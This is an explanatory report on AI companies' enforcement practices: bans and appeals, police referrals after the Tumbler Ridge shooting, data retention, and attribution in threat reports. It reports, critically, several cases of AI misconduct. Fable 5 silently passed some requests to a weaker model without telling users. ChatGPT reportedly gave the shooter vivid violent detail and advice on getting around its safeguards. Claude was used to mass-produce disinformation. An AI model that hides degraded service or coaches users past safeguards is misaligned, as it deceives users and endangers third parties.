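Users can contest a decision only if they know about it. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. Anthropic disclosed in the system card, a safety document published with the model, that Fable 5 would pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without notifying the user. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) that this disclosure was buried in 319 pages. AI developers using Fable 5 might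 therefore get the weaker model's work without knowing it.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim was to slow AI self-improvement, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and give everyone else access.

Anthropic kept the restriction but promised, the day after the release, to stop hiding it. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, and apologised. The company defended the restriction by saying that its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude, and that it did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States, for instance by optimising their chips. It added that the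 restriction would not affect the vast majority of programming and machine-learning work.

One argument for keeping some safeguards hidden is that telling people exactly which requests trigger them helps dishonest users find requests that don't. This argument is strongest for skilled abusers who are testing the system, and much weaker for a broad category of technical work that many honest people do. A silent downgrade can also spoil research, because someone comparing models might record the weaker model's answers as Fable 5's. Anthropic's promise covered requests about frontier AI development, so it did not settle whether users should know about other forms of steering.

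Banned users can at least see that they have been banned, but they may not know why. Some banned Claude users have complained on public forums that Anthropic never told them what they had done. These posts give only the users' side and can't show how common the problem is. The complaint is still serious, because an innocent person who doesn't know whether a conversation, a payment or a location caused the ban has little to base an appeal on.

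### What the appeal figures can and can't show

Anthropic publishes enforcement totals every six months on its Transparency Hub web page. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). In July 2026, it reported 11.4 million for the first half of that year (Anthropic, 2026). The last three columns of the table are calculated from these rounded totals.

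| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

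Neither of the last two columns is a reliable error rate. For the first half of 2026, one would imply that about one ban in ten was wrong, and the other that fewer than one in 250 was.

People who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone who is banned. Someone with a good case has a reason to appeal, while a fraudster who runs 100 accounts will probably abandon the banned ones and open more. Innocent people may well be overrepresented among the appeals. If so, the share of appeals that succeed overstates how often bans are wrong.

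Reversals per ban can mislead in the opposite direction because this measure counts every ban that nobody appealed as correct. Some innocent users don't know they can appeal, don't expect it to work, or switch to a competitor's chatbot instead. Reviewers may also uphold a bad ban or restore an account that should have stayed closed. And since a person banned in June may appeal in July, the appeals and reversals in one period don't all relate to that period's bans.

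The two measures differ widely. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, but if the bans nobody appealed had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrongful. That assumption is probably far too pessimistic, but the published totals aren't enough to tell by how much.

A better estimate would come from a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed. Reviewers would examine each account without knowing the original decision. They would also need a sample of open accounts to find abusers who were missed. Anthropic publishes no such audit with its totals. The Hub also doesn't give the number of accounts in use, so an ordinary user can't work out the chance of being banned by mistake.

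### Why did bans jump in 2026?

Bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next, and appeals rose by nearly the same factor, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason for the increase alongside the figures.

Appeals per ban hardly changed, which is weak evidence against one possible explanation, a flood of fake accounts opened by software. Such a flood would probably have lowered the ratio, because most of those accounts would have had no disappointed customer to file an appeal. But resellers can also appeal, and software could help them file many appeals.

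The rise in successful appeals is more worrying. It may mean that new detection methods caught more ordinary users, but it could equally mean that reviewers became more lenient or that Anthropic got better at recognising its own mistakes. The workload also grew, from fewer than 300 appeals a day in the previous period to about 2,200 a day (398,000 in six months).

Anthropic has also expanded its published grounds for enforcement. Both 2025 editions of the Hub mentioned only violations of its usage policy. Since January 2026, Anthropic has also listed breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its rules on supported regions. The totals may therefore include people who used Claude for innocent work from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. But the longer list first appeared with the figures for late 2025, when there were 1.45 million bans, so the new wording alone can't explain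 the jump that followed.

Growth must account for some of the increase in bans. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times what it had been a year earlier, and it banned about 16.5 times as many accounts. But revenue is a poor guide to the number of accounts, since a free account brings in nothing and one business may spend millions. Bans also fell by more than a third between late 2024 and early 2025, even though the business was growing.

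The 832 bans for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026 are a tiny part of totals like the 11.4 million banned accounts. Most of those accounts presumably broke more ordinary rules, but Anthropic doesn't divide the total by reason. In the first half of 2026 it also sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, though a report is not the same as a ban.

The lack of categories also makes it hard to compare companies. Suppose OpenAI and Google blocked suspicious sign-ups before an account was created, while Anthropic let the accounts open and closed them an hour later. Anthropic would report far more bans even if all three companies stopped the same people. A fair comparison would need the same definition of an account and the same grounds for closing one, with free and paid accounts counted separately.

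### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Nolan reported Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. The estimate comes from the company's *S-1*, the prospectus that US regulators require before a company first sells its shares to the public, which Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), the estimate covers January to September and counts revenue recorded before Anthropic limited or ended those customers' access.

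Anthropic filed an amended version a week later, and articles such as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) repeated the estimate in November. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the nine months, so the flagged customers brought in about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

The $2 billion paid to Anthropic covers violations other than hacking and scams. The November article describes the violations as breaches of either the usage policies or the commercial terms, and Vedomosti's account includes unauthorised resale and access from unsupported countries. A Barron's article carried by Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, suggested that the figure probably also includes payments from other AI laboratories that trained their models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation.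 This is Barron's own guess, but it is plausible because distillation can require a very large number of answers. The amended filing gave no further detail on how distillation affects revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

The estimate leaves out violators whom Anthropic hasn't found. The company warned that the figure may change as its monitoring improves and uncovers older activity. But the estimate also seems to count everything the known violators spent, even on legitimate work, so a large business that broke one rule could add a lot to the total.

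Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, so a customer who breaks the rules for three months before the company acts has brought in three months of revenue. That gives the company an incentive to act slowly, especially while it is preparing to sell shares and wants to keep growing. Anthropic described this delay as common across the industry. It expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September 2026 and expects the share of revenue from customers who break the rules to shrink. It also told investors that enforcement could reduce its revenue and slow its growth, and that some customers might come back through replacement accounts.

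The financial pressure varies by account. Free accounts use computing power and pay no subscription fees, so closing them saves money. Closing a big customer's account can be expensive. Around 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over the 12 months to September 2026, and the top five supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. A company that thought only about money would ban free users more readily than its largest customers, whose misuse might also do the most damage.

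Anthropic has commercial reasons to act against large customers too. Distillation can help a competitor build a cheaper rival to Claude, and a serious hacking case can scare away honest businesses. Rule-breakers also use computing power, some of which Anthropic was buying at high short-term prices in the third quarter, so its profit from them was smaller than the revenue. The estimate is not evidence that Anthropic delayed a ban to keep a customer's money. To test for that, an outsider would need to know how long Anthropic took to act after it first had strong evidence of a violation, for large and small customers separately.

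## When may the company read a conversation or tell the authorities?

A ban affects only what someone can do with the company's product, but the company may also report a user to a child-protection body or the police. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, and police and courts can demand records about a user who is already under investigation. A company may also choose to warn the police that someone seems about to hurt another person. The law gives much less guidance on that choice, and one such decision in Canada has led to lawsuits.

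### Who reads a flagged conversation?

Software checks far more conversations than people could. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation about violence reaches a person. After software flags it, a trained reviewer reads the flagged part and the rest of the conversation, and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. Investigators then assess the risk against structured criteria, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. OpenAI limits what reviewers can see and requires them to keep it confidential.

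A human reviews the conversation because software can detect the subject but miss the user's reason for writing about it. A crime novelist, a historian and someone afraid of a former partner may all write about a killing.

People also read AI conversations for reasons unrelated to abuse. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* mentions contractors who check the quality of Microsoft Copilot's image editor and can see users' prompts, uploaded photos and edited pictures. Some of this material was sexual, disturbing or possibly illegal, but their job was to judge whether the edits were accurate, not to report anyone.

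### Reports that the law requires

A US company that learns of child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The law doesn't require companies to search for it, though OpenAI and Anthropic both do. NCMEC has taken such reports through its CyberTipline since 1998, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. A report can include the material and details of the user and the child, and NCMEC reviews it before passing it to the police. The company has far less to decide than in a case of threatened violence, because it doesn't have to judge whether anyone is in immediate danger.

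Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports between January and June 2026. Image matching produced 12,614 of them, or about 84%. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for uncatalogued material, and 193 concerned other dangers to children, such as grooming and trafficking. The published breakdown doesn't account for the remaining 254.

The classifier covers some of what image matching misses. It probably makes more mistakes, because it judges pictures that no one has identified before, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many of the 2,018 reports proved correct. The reports may still matter more than you would expect from their number, because a new picture could show a child whose abuse the police don't yet know about, while a catalogued one has already come to somebody's attention.

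The 15,079 can't be compared directly with the 613 given for early 2025, which appears to count pieces of content instead of reports.

OpenAI's numbers show how much this difference can matter. According to TechStory, OpenAI filed 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold increase. The pieces of content in those reports increased only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559, because the earlier reports covered more than three pieces each on average and the later ones about one. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content. OpenAI says that it may file several reports about the same user or picture and that the total includes follow-up reports, so the number of people it reported could be much lower.

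OpenAI filed more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026. This gap is poor evidence about which product attracts more abusers, because the companies differ in how many users they have, how many pictures those users upload and perhaps how the companies file reports.

### Requests from police and courts

OpenAI sorts the requests it receives into three groups. Non-content requests, such as subpoenas, are for information about an account other than what the user wrote. Content requests are for the conversations. In an emergency request, the authorities ask for data quickly because they think someone's life or safety is at risk. The table combines the figures OpenAI published for late 2025 with its newer totals.

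| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

The total rose from 309 to 794, which is still small for a product with hundreds of millions of users. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for most of the ordinary requests but for only one of the ten emergency requests. The numbers don't show why, but OpenAI may have doubted that there was an emergency or had no data on the person.

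Anthropic handles the same types of request and publishes its own reports every six months. In all these cases, the authorities already suspect someone or fear for someone's safety, and they ask the company for evidence. When the company reports someone without being asked, it must judge from the conversation alone whether a stranger is dangerous.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and a sibling at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and a member of staff before shooting herself. Police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

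OpenAI had known about the Canadian shooting suspect for months before the attack. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the company's software flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Staff reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police, then banned the account but did not report her, according to the letter. Her conversations had described violent scenarios, and employees discussed whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026).

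In 2025, OpenAI's rule was to refer a case to police if the activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to a company statement quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI said it had not found credible or imminent planning by the shooter. It also said it tries not to refer too many people because unannounced police visits to people's homes can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns.

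The ban didn't keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT because she had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users had missed. The company discovered that account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

Others had seen warning signs too. Police knew about her mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home, though she or her family later got them back, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*. She had also made a Roblox game about shooting people in a shopping mall, although it had only seven visits.

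In September 2026, Mother Jones published what it described as details of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. According to the magazine, ChatGPT vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and advised her on how to get around its safeguards. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that the magazine did not describe its sources. If the details are right, the failure began when ChatGPT gave answers it should not have given, before anyone at OpenAI had to decide whether to contact the police.

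### What OpenAI and Canada changed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

OpenAI had begun to loosen its referral rule before the shooting. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the company had started working on the criteria with mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago". Under the new rule, a user doesn't have to mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to conclude that violence may be imminent. She said that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today, but she did not mention any review of old bans under the new rule. Such a review might have led someone to look at Van Rootselaar's account again before February.

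O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, regular checks on how sensitive the automated systems are, and referrals to local helplines for users in distress.

On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say which countries received the referrals or how many led to charges (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). It plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It is also giving ChatGPT the ability to end a chat when a user fixates on seriously harming someone, and it may pause the accounts of people whose chats repeatedly end this way (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). Ending a chat prevents the model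 from encouraging the person further, but it also removes the chance to calm them down, and they may carry on with another chatbot whose owner monitors less.

Canada has mostly responded with lawsuits and a bill. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleging that the company should have told the police. Families and survivors have also sued. No court has yet found OpenAI responsible. The province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, but the federal justice minister's office replied that existing law applies to technology companies, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

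The government prefers Bill C-34, which would impose a duty to act responsibly on companies that run AI chatbots. They would have to reduce the risk of harmful answers and have procedures for crises that involve self-harm, suicide or violence. The law firm Osler expects the bill to reach general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. It thinks ChatGPT and Claude meet most of the definition and that a company's internal assistant probably doesn't, in Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*

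In early December the bill was still before a committee of the House of Commons, and MediaPolicy.ca expected the committee to amend it (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). It must still pass both the House and the Senate (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026). The duties described so far mostly concern how a chatbot treats its user, and do not specify how much evidence of danger a company should need before it calls the police.

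### What happens after a referral

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. One of the two news reports it cited in support concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans with ChatGPT over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic bracelet and banned from approaching his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. That would be a serious omission, because the replies could show whether he was using ChatGPT to write fiction or whether it had encouraged him.

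A Florida case had a clearer result. A 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which gave two months of his conversations to the local sheriff in May. Police arrested him that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to stalking, written threats and unlawful use of a phone. Telegrafi's *Shkroi në ChatGPT planet për përdhunimin dhe vrasjen e ish-të dashurës* reports that he received eight years' probation. He had allegedly also harassed the woman with calls and messages after they separated, so the police had evidence besides his ChatGPT conversations.

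He had claimed in the chats to own several guns. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that his lawyer later said he owned none. A reviewer who sees only the chat can't easily check such a claim. The arrest also came more than a month after the deadline he had set himself, which is late for a system meant to catch imminent danger. It isn't clear how much of that time passed before OpenAI contacted the FBI.

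Anthropic also reports users. Business Today describes a Florida woman who used Claude as a diary. Software flagged an entry, and a reviewer judged it a credible threat and told the police. She is now charged with making a written threat. The law requires the writer to make the threat in a way that another person may view, and she may have thought nobody would read her diary, so her case may test how broadly the law applies.

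According to Business Today's paraphrase, Anthropic allows disclosure in limited emergencies when it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two voluntary police reports by the company within six weeks and criticised it for not publishing a threshold for either. One concerned a San Francisco user who had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Companies have to take threats to their own staff seriously, but they aren't neutral when judging them.

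Companies usually treat suicide differently from violence against others. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the feelings of users who want to hurt themselves and steer them towards help, but sends threats against others to human reviewers, who may call the police. If software and reviewers detect acute distress in a teenager, OpenAI may also alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's, but it doesn't let the parent read the conversation. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact to receive similar alerts. A relative may be more useful than a police officer to someone who is suicidal, unless the relative is part of the problem.

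### How low should the threshold be?

One argument for reporting sooner is that a missed warning can lead to deaths, which is worse than frightening a family with an unnecessary police visit. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called OpenAI's failure to report Van Rootselaar "a missed opportunity", according to The Straits Times. OpenAI had only her chats to go on, but the police could have compared them with what they already knew about her health and the guns.

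Nobody can be sure a report would have saved anyone, since the police had already dealt with the household and the guns had still been returned. In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026), David Bruno, a cybersecurity expert who supports Bill C-34, warns against assuming it would have. OpenAI may have been right that nothing was imminent in June 2025, because the attack came eight months later. But that is as much a weakness of the old rule as a defence of OpenAI, since a test of imminence works badly for someone who becomes dangerous over most of a year, though it works for someone who plans to attack this weekend.

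The main argument for a high threshold is that a lower one would produce too many false alarms. Real attackers are so rare that most reports under a loose rule would probably concern harmless people, as with classifier flags. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI would already make roughly 800 referrals a year. A much looser rule could easily produce several times as many, and officers who keep finding nothing may stop taking the reports seriously.

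Supporters of a lower threshold can answer that human reviewers remove many false alarms before the police hear of them, and that police can often make a few checks without visiting anyone's home. But the filtering depends on how well the reviewers judge, and the police response depends on the force, because OpenAI can't control what an officer does with a report.

A low threshold for police referrals may also discourage people from asking for help. Someone with unwanted violent thoughts might tell a chatbot what they would never tell a friend, but keep quiet if they thought the police might read it. The effect may not be large, since therapists in many US states have a duty to warn about dangerous patients and people still go to therapy. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while a reviewer has only the text of a stranger's conversation. How many people a referral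 rule deters is unknown and would be hard to measure, because people who keep quiet leave no record.

Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, objects on principle, and warned in the same article against letting AI companies become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". One reply is that the companies already scan conversations and read the flagged ones, so reporting a dangerous user to the police requires no extra reading. That is true of Van Rootselaar, whose conversations staff had already reviewed, but a lower threshold for reporting would generally require people to read more conversations to decide which ones to report. The Brazilian case also shows that a report can reach another country's government. A rule could be dangerous in countries where the police jail people for their opinions, even if it seems reasonable where the police are trustworthy.

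Legal pressure may push companies to report too many people to the authorities. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association fears that platforms will suppress lawful expression to avoid fines under Bill C-34, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. The same fear could affect these reports, because a company risks much less by reporting a harmless person than by failing to report a killer.

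The case for loosening the rule somewhat is fairly strong, since OpenAI itself now says the old one led to the wrong decision about Van Rootselaar. But a case whose outcome is already known is a weak test of a new rule. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how many of the 200-odd referrals police found credible and how many led them to harmless people. Bruno argues that companies should have to document serious failures and let a regulator inspect the evidence, which would also show whether they had set a sensible threshold.

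### When the company keeps nothing to read

A reviewer can only read a conversation that the company has stored. Anthropic stores the conversations of people on its consumer plans, but some businesses have zero-data-retention contracts, under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts and answers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that software analyses each exchange and then discards it. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers, and it may store conversations where the law requires it or where it needs them to combat misuse.

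These contracts protect trade secrets and patients' records, but they also hide misuse spread over several conversations. Anthropic decided that this was too risky for its most capable models. According to the company, from 9 June 2026 it required 30 days of storage for Fable 5, even for organisations that otherwise had zero data retention. It said it did not intend to train on the data. Many customers accepted the security argument but had trouble complying. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see confidential information, and those rules did not permit Anthropic's reviewers to see it.

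On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review the flags. Each element is optional, including customer-controlled encryption keys and a review process in which no Anthropic employee reads anything. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. They also need staff to handle the alerts. A large bank probably has such staff, but a small firm may not.

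The new system was due to arrive in phases from the autumn. Until it was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention. For some months, it accepted a gap in monitoring that it had described as a danger in the same announcement. It presumably trusted these customers, but anyone who stole a customer's password would get the same privacy.

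The arrangement also means that if no one at Anthropic reads a flagged conversation, the customer has to decide whether to discipline an employee, call the police or do nothing. That works well against an outsider with stolen credentials, because the customer will want to stop them. It offers much less protection when the person misusing Claude runs the customer's business or handles its alerts.

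## How does an investigation become a public threat report?

Investigators need much more evidence than a suspicious conversation before they can publicly describe an organised operation. Anthropic's process has six steps, from detection to sharing the findings. A case the company published in September 2026, labelled GTG-54002, illustrates both the process and its limits. Investigators connected one Claude account to about 70 fake news websites, an X account for each site, more than 250 other X accounts that posted comments, and a French advertising agency. They couldn't establish who was paying for the operation.

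### Finding the account

Anthropic found the account while investigating other influence operations, apparently in central Africa. A similar network that wrote about countries nobody was studying might have lasted longer.

Another case in the same report began with an outside tip. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes how researchers obtained two invoices for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, each for a little over €20 a month. The email addresses on the invoices led them to a coordinator of Russian influence work in the Central African Republic, and they told both AI companies. OpenAI linked the subscriptions to a group of accounts whose owners mostly asked for translations, press summaries and open-source research. All Eyes on Wagner noted that such requests wouldn't immediately trigger safeguards.

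A tip can be misleading. Somebody might forge an invoice to get a rival banned, for example, so investigators look for support in their own records. In the Central African case, Anthropic said the outside reporting helped start its review and also confirmed the identities of the people involved, which makes the confirmation less independent than it sounds.

### What the logs and public records contained

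In the GTG-54002 case, Anthropic's logs contained requests for original articles and for rewritten versions of real journalists' work. Every prompt specified the same output format, exact lengths, and three or four links to other articles, so that software could publish the results automatically. The operator had Claude rewrite the same story in opposite political directions, add politics to stories that had none, and move stories to unrelated countries without their original context.

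Investigators had to look outside the company to find out where the articles went. The websites all ran on shared infrastructure and had been registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Most of the fake X accounts were created in June and July that year, and many of the commenting accounts used AI-generated profile photos. On 11 September the sites published almost identical articles about the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

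Anthropic doesn't label each finding by source, so the second column of this table is partly inference.

| Finding | Likely source | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts and their fixed format | Anthropic's logs | No |
| Shared infrastructure and registration dates | Domain and hosting records | Largely, if they have the list of sites |
| Age and photos of the commenting accounts | Public X profiles | Yes, while the accounts stay online |
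| Matching articles on 11 September | The websites | Yes, if copies survive |
| The French agency's role | Not explained | Not from the published evidence |
| The paying customers | Unknown | No |

Shared infrastructure can mislead investigators because thousands of unrelated websites may use the same server. But in this case they had an identifier for a single deployment, which Anthropic says ties the network to one account.

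### Who was behind it?

Attribution can stop at several points. Investigators may know who typed the prompts but not who employed that person, or know the employer but not the client. Anthropic attributed GTG-54002 to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France, but didn't explain in its case study what tied the agency to the account. It might have been a payment, an email address or something in the prompts. The French registrations are consistent with this attribution, but they would also be consistent with many other French companies. Anthropic may have withheld the evidence for privacy reasons or to avoid teaching other operators what to hide, but without it readers can't verify the link.

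The evidence about clients is weaker. The network published 318 articles about the DRC, which typically supported the Congolese government's position on Rwanda and mineral deals. In the first few weeks, most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts had ties to the DRC. Anthropic took these as signs that one or more clients might have a stake in the conflict, but it couldn't confirm who the clients were and found no evidence that a government directed the work. The 318 articles are less than 4% of the at least 8,913 that the network published, so their number alone is weak evidence of who the client was.

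Anthropic also wrote that the network changed its politics to suit whoever was paying. That would explain why it rewrote stories for opposing camps, but an agency might also rewrite stories this way to attract search traffic and sell advertising.

Some press coverage was less cautious than Anthropic. Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026) described LKM as serving clients with strong interests in the conflict, as though Anthropic had confirmed it. PressAfrik's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, republished from the French broadcaster RFI, correctly stated that the clients remained unidentified.

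### How sure are the investigators?

Threat reports borrow their cautious wording from intelligence work. "Likely" describes how probable a conclusion is, while "high confidence" describes how good the evidence for it is, and neither means that the conclusion is certain. In June 2025, OpenAI described some operations as likely Chinese, one as "apparently from the Philippines" and others as "potentially linked with Russia and Iran". These are different claims, but headlines can leave out the qualifiers and present them all as fact.

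Anthropic had high confidence that four users were supplying content to Russian state media. The evidence included a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that exactly matched Claude's text. But Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

Users sometimes identify themselves. People in three Iranian operations used foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their location, but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversations with Claude. OpenAI learned of a campaign against government critics when a Chinese law enforcement official asked ChatGPT to review reports on it, CyberScoop reported in February 2026. Such statements are strong evidence, but investigators still have to check them because people can lie to a chatbot about where they work.

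A reused account detail can connect a user to a known group. OpenAI found that the email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The activity overlapped with that of hackers two security firms were already tracking. The users also wrote in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry. Language and choice of target are weaker evidence than a shared address, because many people speak Chinese and several governments might be interested in the same target.

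Stolen accounts can point investigators to the wrong person. For a month, one political hacker used other people's API keys, the credentials that let software call Claude, and the traffic at first appeared to Anthropic to come from the keys' owners. An attacker's skill has also become a poor clue to who is responsible, because AI lets one person do work that used to require a team.

Investigators can also wrongly assume that a group controls an operation because the operation favours it. A man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news that favoured the Awami League, a political party. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid him, and its report treated that question separately from the political slant of the content.

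### Why the same hackers have several names

GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for an actor it has observed abusing AI. A label lets investigators track an actor whose real name they don't know. The second digit seems to indicate the type of activity. It is 0 for the hacking groups GTG-10007 and GTG-20006, and 4 for the influence operations GTG-24015 and GTG-54002.

OpenAI often names the operation instead of the people behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a scam called "Date Bait" and a covert influence operation called "Fish Food". Such names are easier to remember, and they don't imply that OpenAI knows who was responsible. OpenAI used "Stop News" for a Russian operation in October 2024 and again a year later, when it banned accounts trying to produce content for the same operation. *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes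 the activity only as apparently consistent with the work of a marketing company.

Security firms each have their own names for hacking groups. The hackers in OpenAI's phishing case overlap with a group that Proofpoint calls UNK_DROPPITCH and Volexity calls UTA0388. Different firms' names don't always refer to exactly the same group, because each firm groups together the activity it can see. One firm's group may cover only part of another's, or include people whom the other firm tracks separately. Anthropic was careful about this with GTG-20006, the suspected Russian espionage group that used hotel Wi-Fi. It said only that its attribution was "consistent with" public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian espionage group.

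### Ban at once or keep watching?

Users who are banned or warned learn that the company has noticed them. They may then open another account or switch to another company's model, where the investigators can't see them. If the company waits, it may discover more accounts or learn who the client is, but the operation keeps using its model in the meantime.

Unlike police who tap a phone, AI companies usually have a user's earlier conversations on file, so they can keep reading an account's history after closing it. A quick ban therefore does less harm to an investigation, because the company loses only the evidence the user would have produced later. The exception is when a customer's contract prevents the company from keeping records.

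The case for waiting is weakest during a hacking attack. In one intrusion that Anthropic described, criminals went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Watching them for another week to identify their accomplices would be hard to justify to the victim. Waiting does less harm when the operation is a set of fake news sites with almost no readers.

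Anthropic doesn't give a date for the ban in GTG-54002. Its report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, at least 11 weeks after the matching articles of 11 September. Investigators may have noticed the articles that day and chosen to keep watching, or they may have found them later. Anthropic says it acted early, meaning before the network had built a real audience. It rated the operation two on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far such content spreads.

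OpenAI and Anthropic both received the Central African invoices. By 7 July, OpenAI had suspended the accounts on its service, while Anthropic was still investigating, according to All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic's September report described employment contracts that required political loyalty, a scoring system for staff and forged government documents. The longer investigation may have helped to uncover this material, or OpenAI may have had less to find because the accounts on its service were used mainly for translation and research.

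### Who receives the findings?

After a ban, Anthropic uses the findings to improve its own detection and shares some of them, including indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as web domains, network addresses or file signatures, that help others recognise the same attack. For GTG-54002, Anthropic published the deployment identifier and a sample of the fake sites with their X accounts. It altered the web addresses so that readers wouldn't open them by accident, and it makes the full list available separately.

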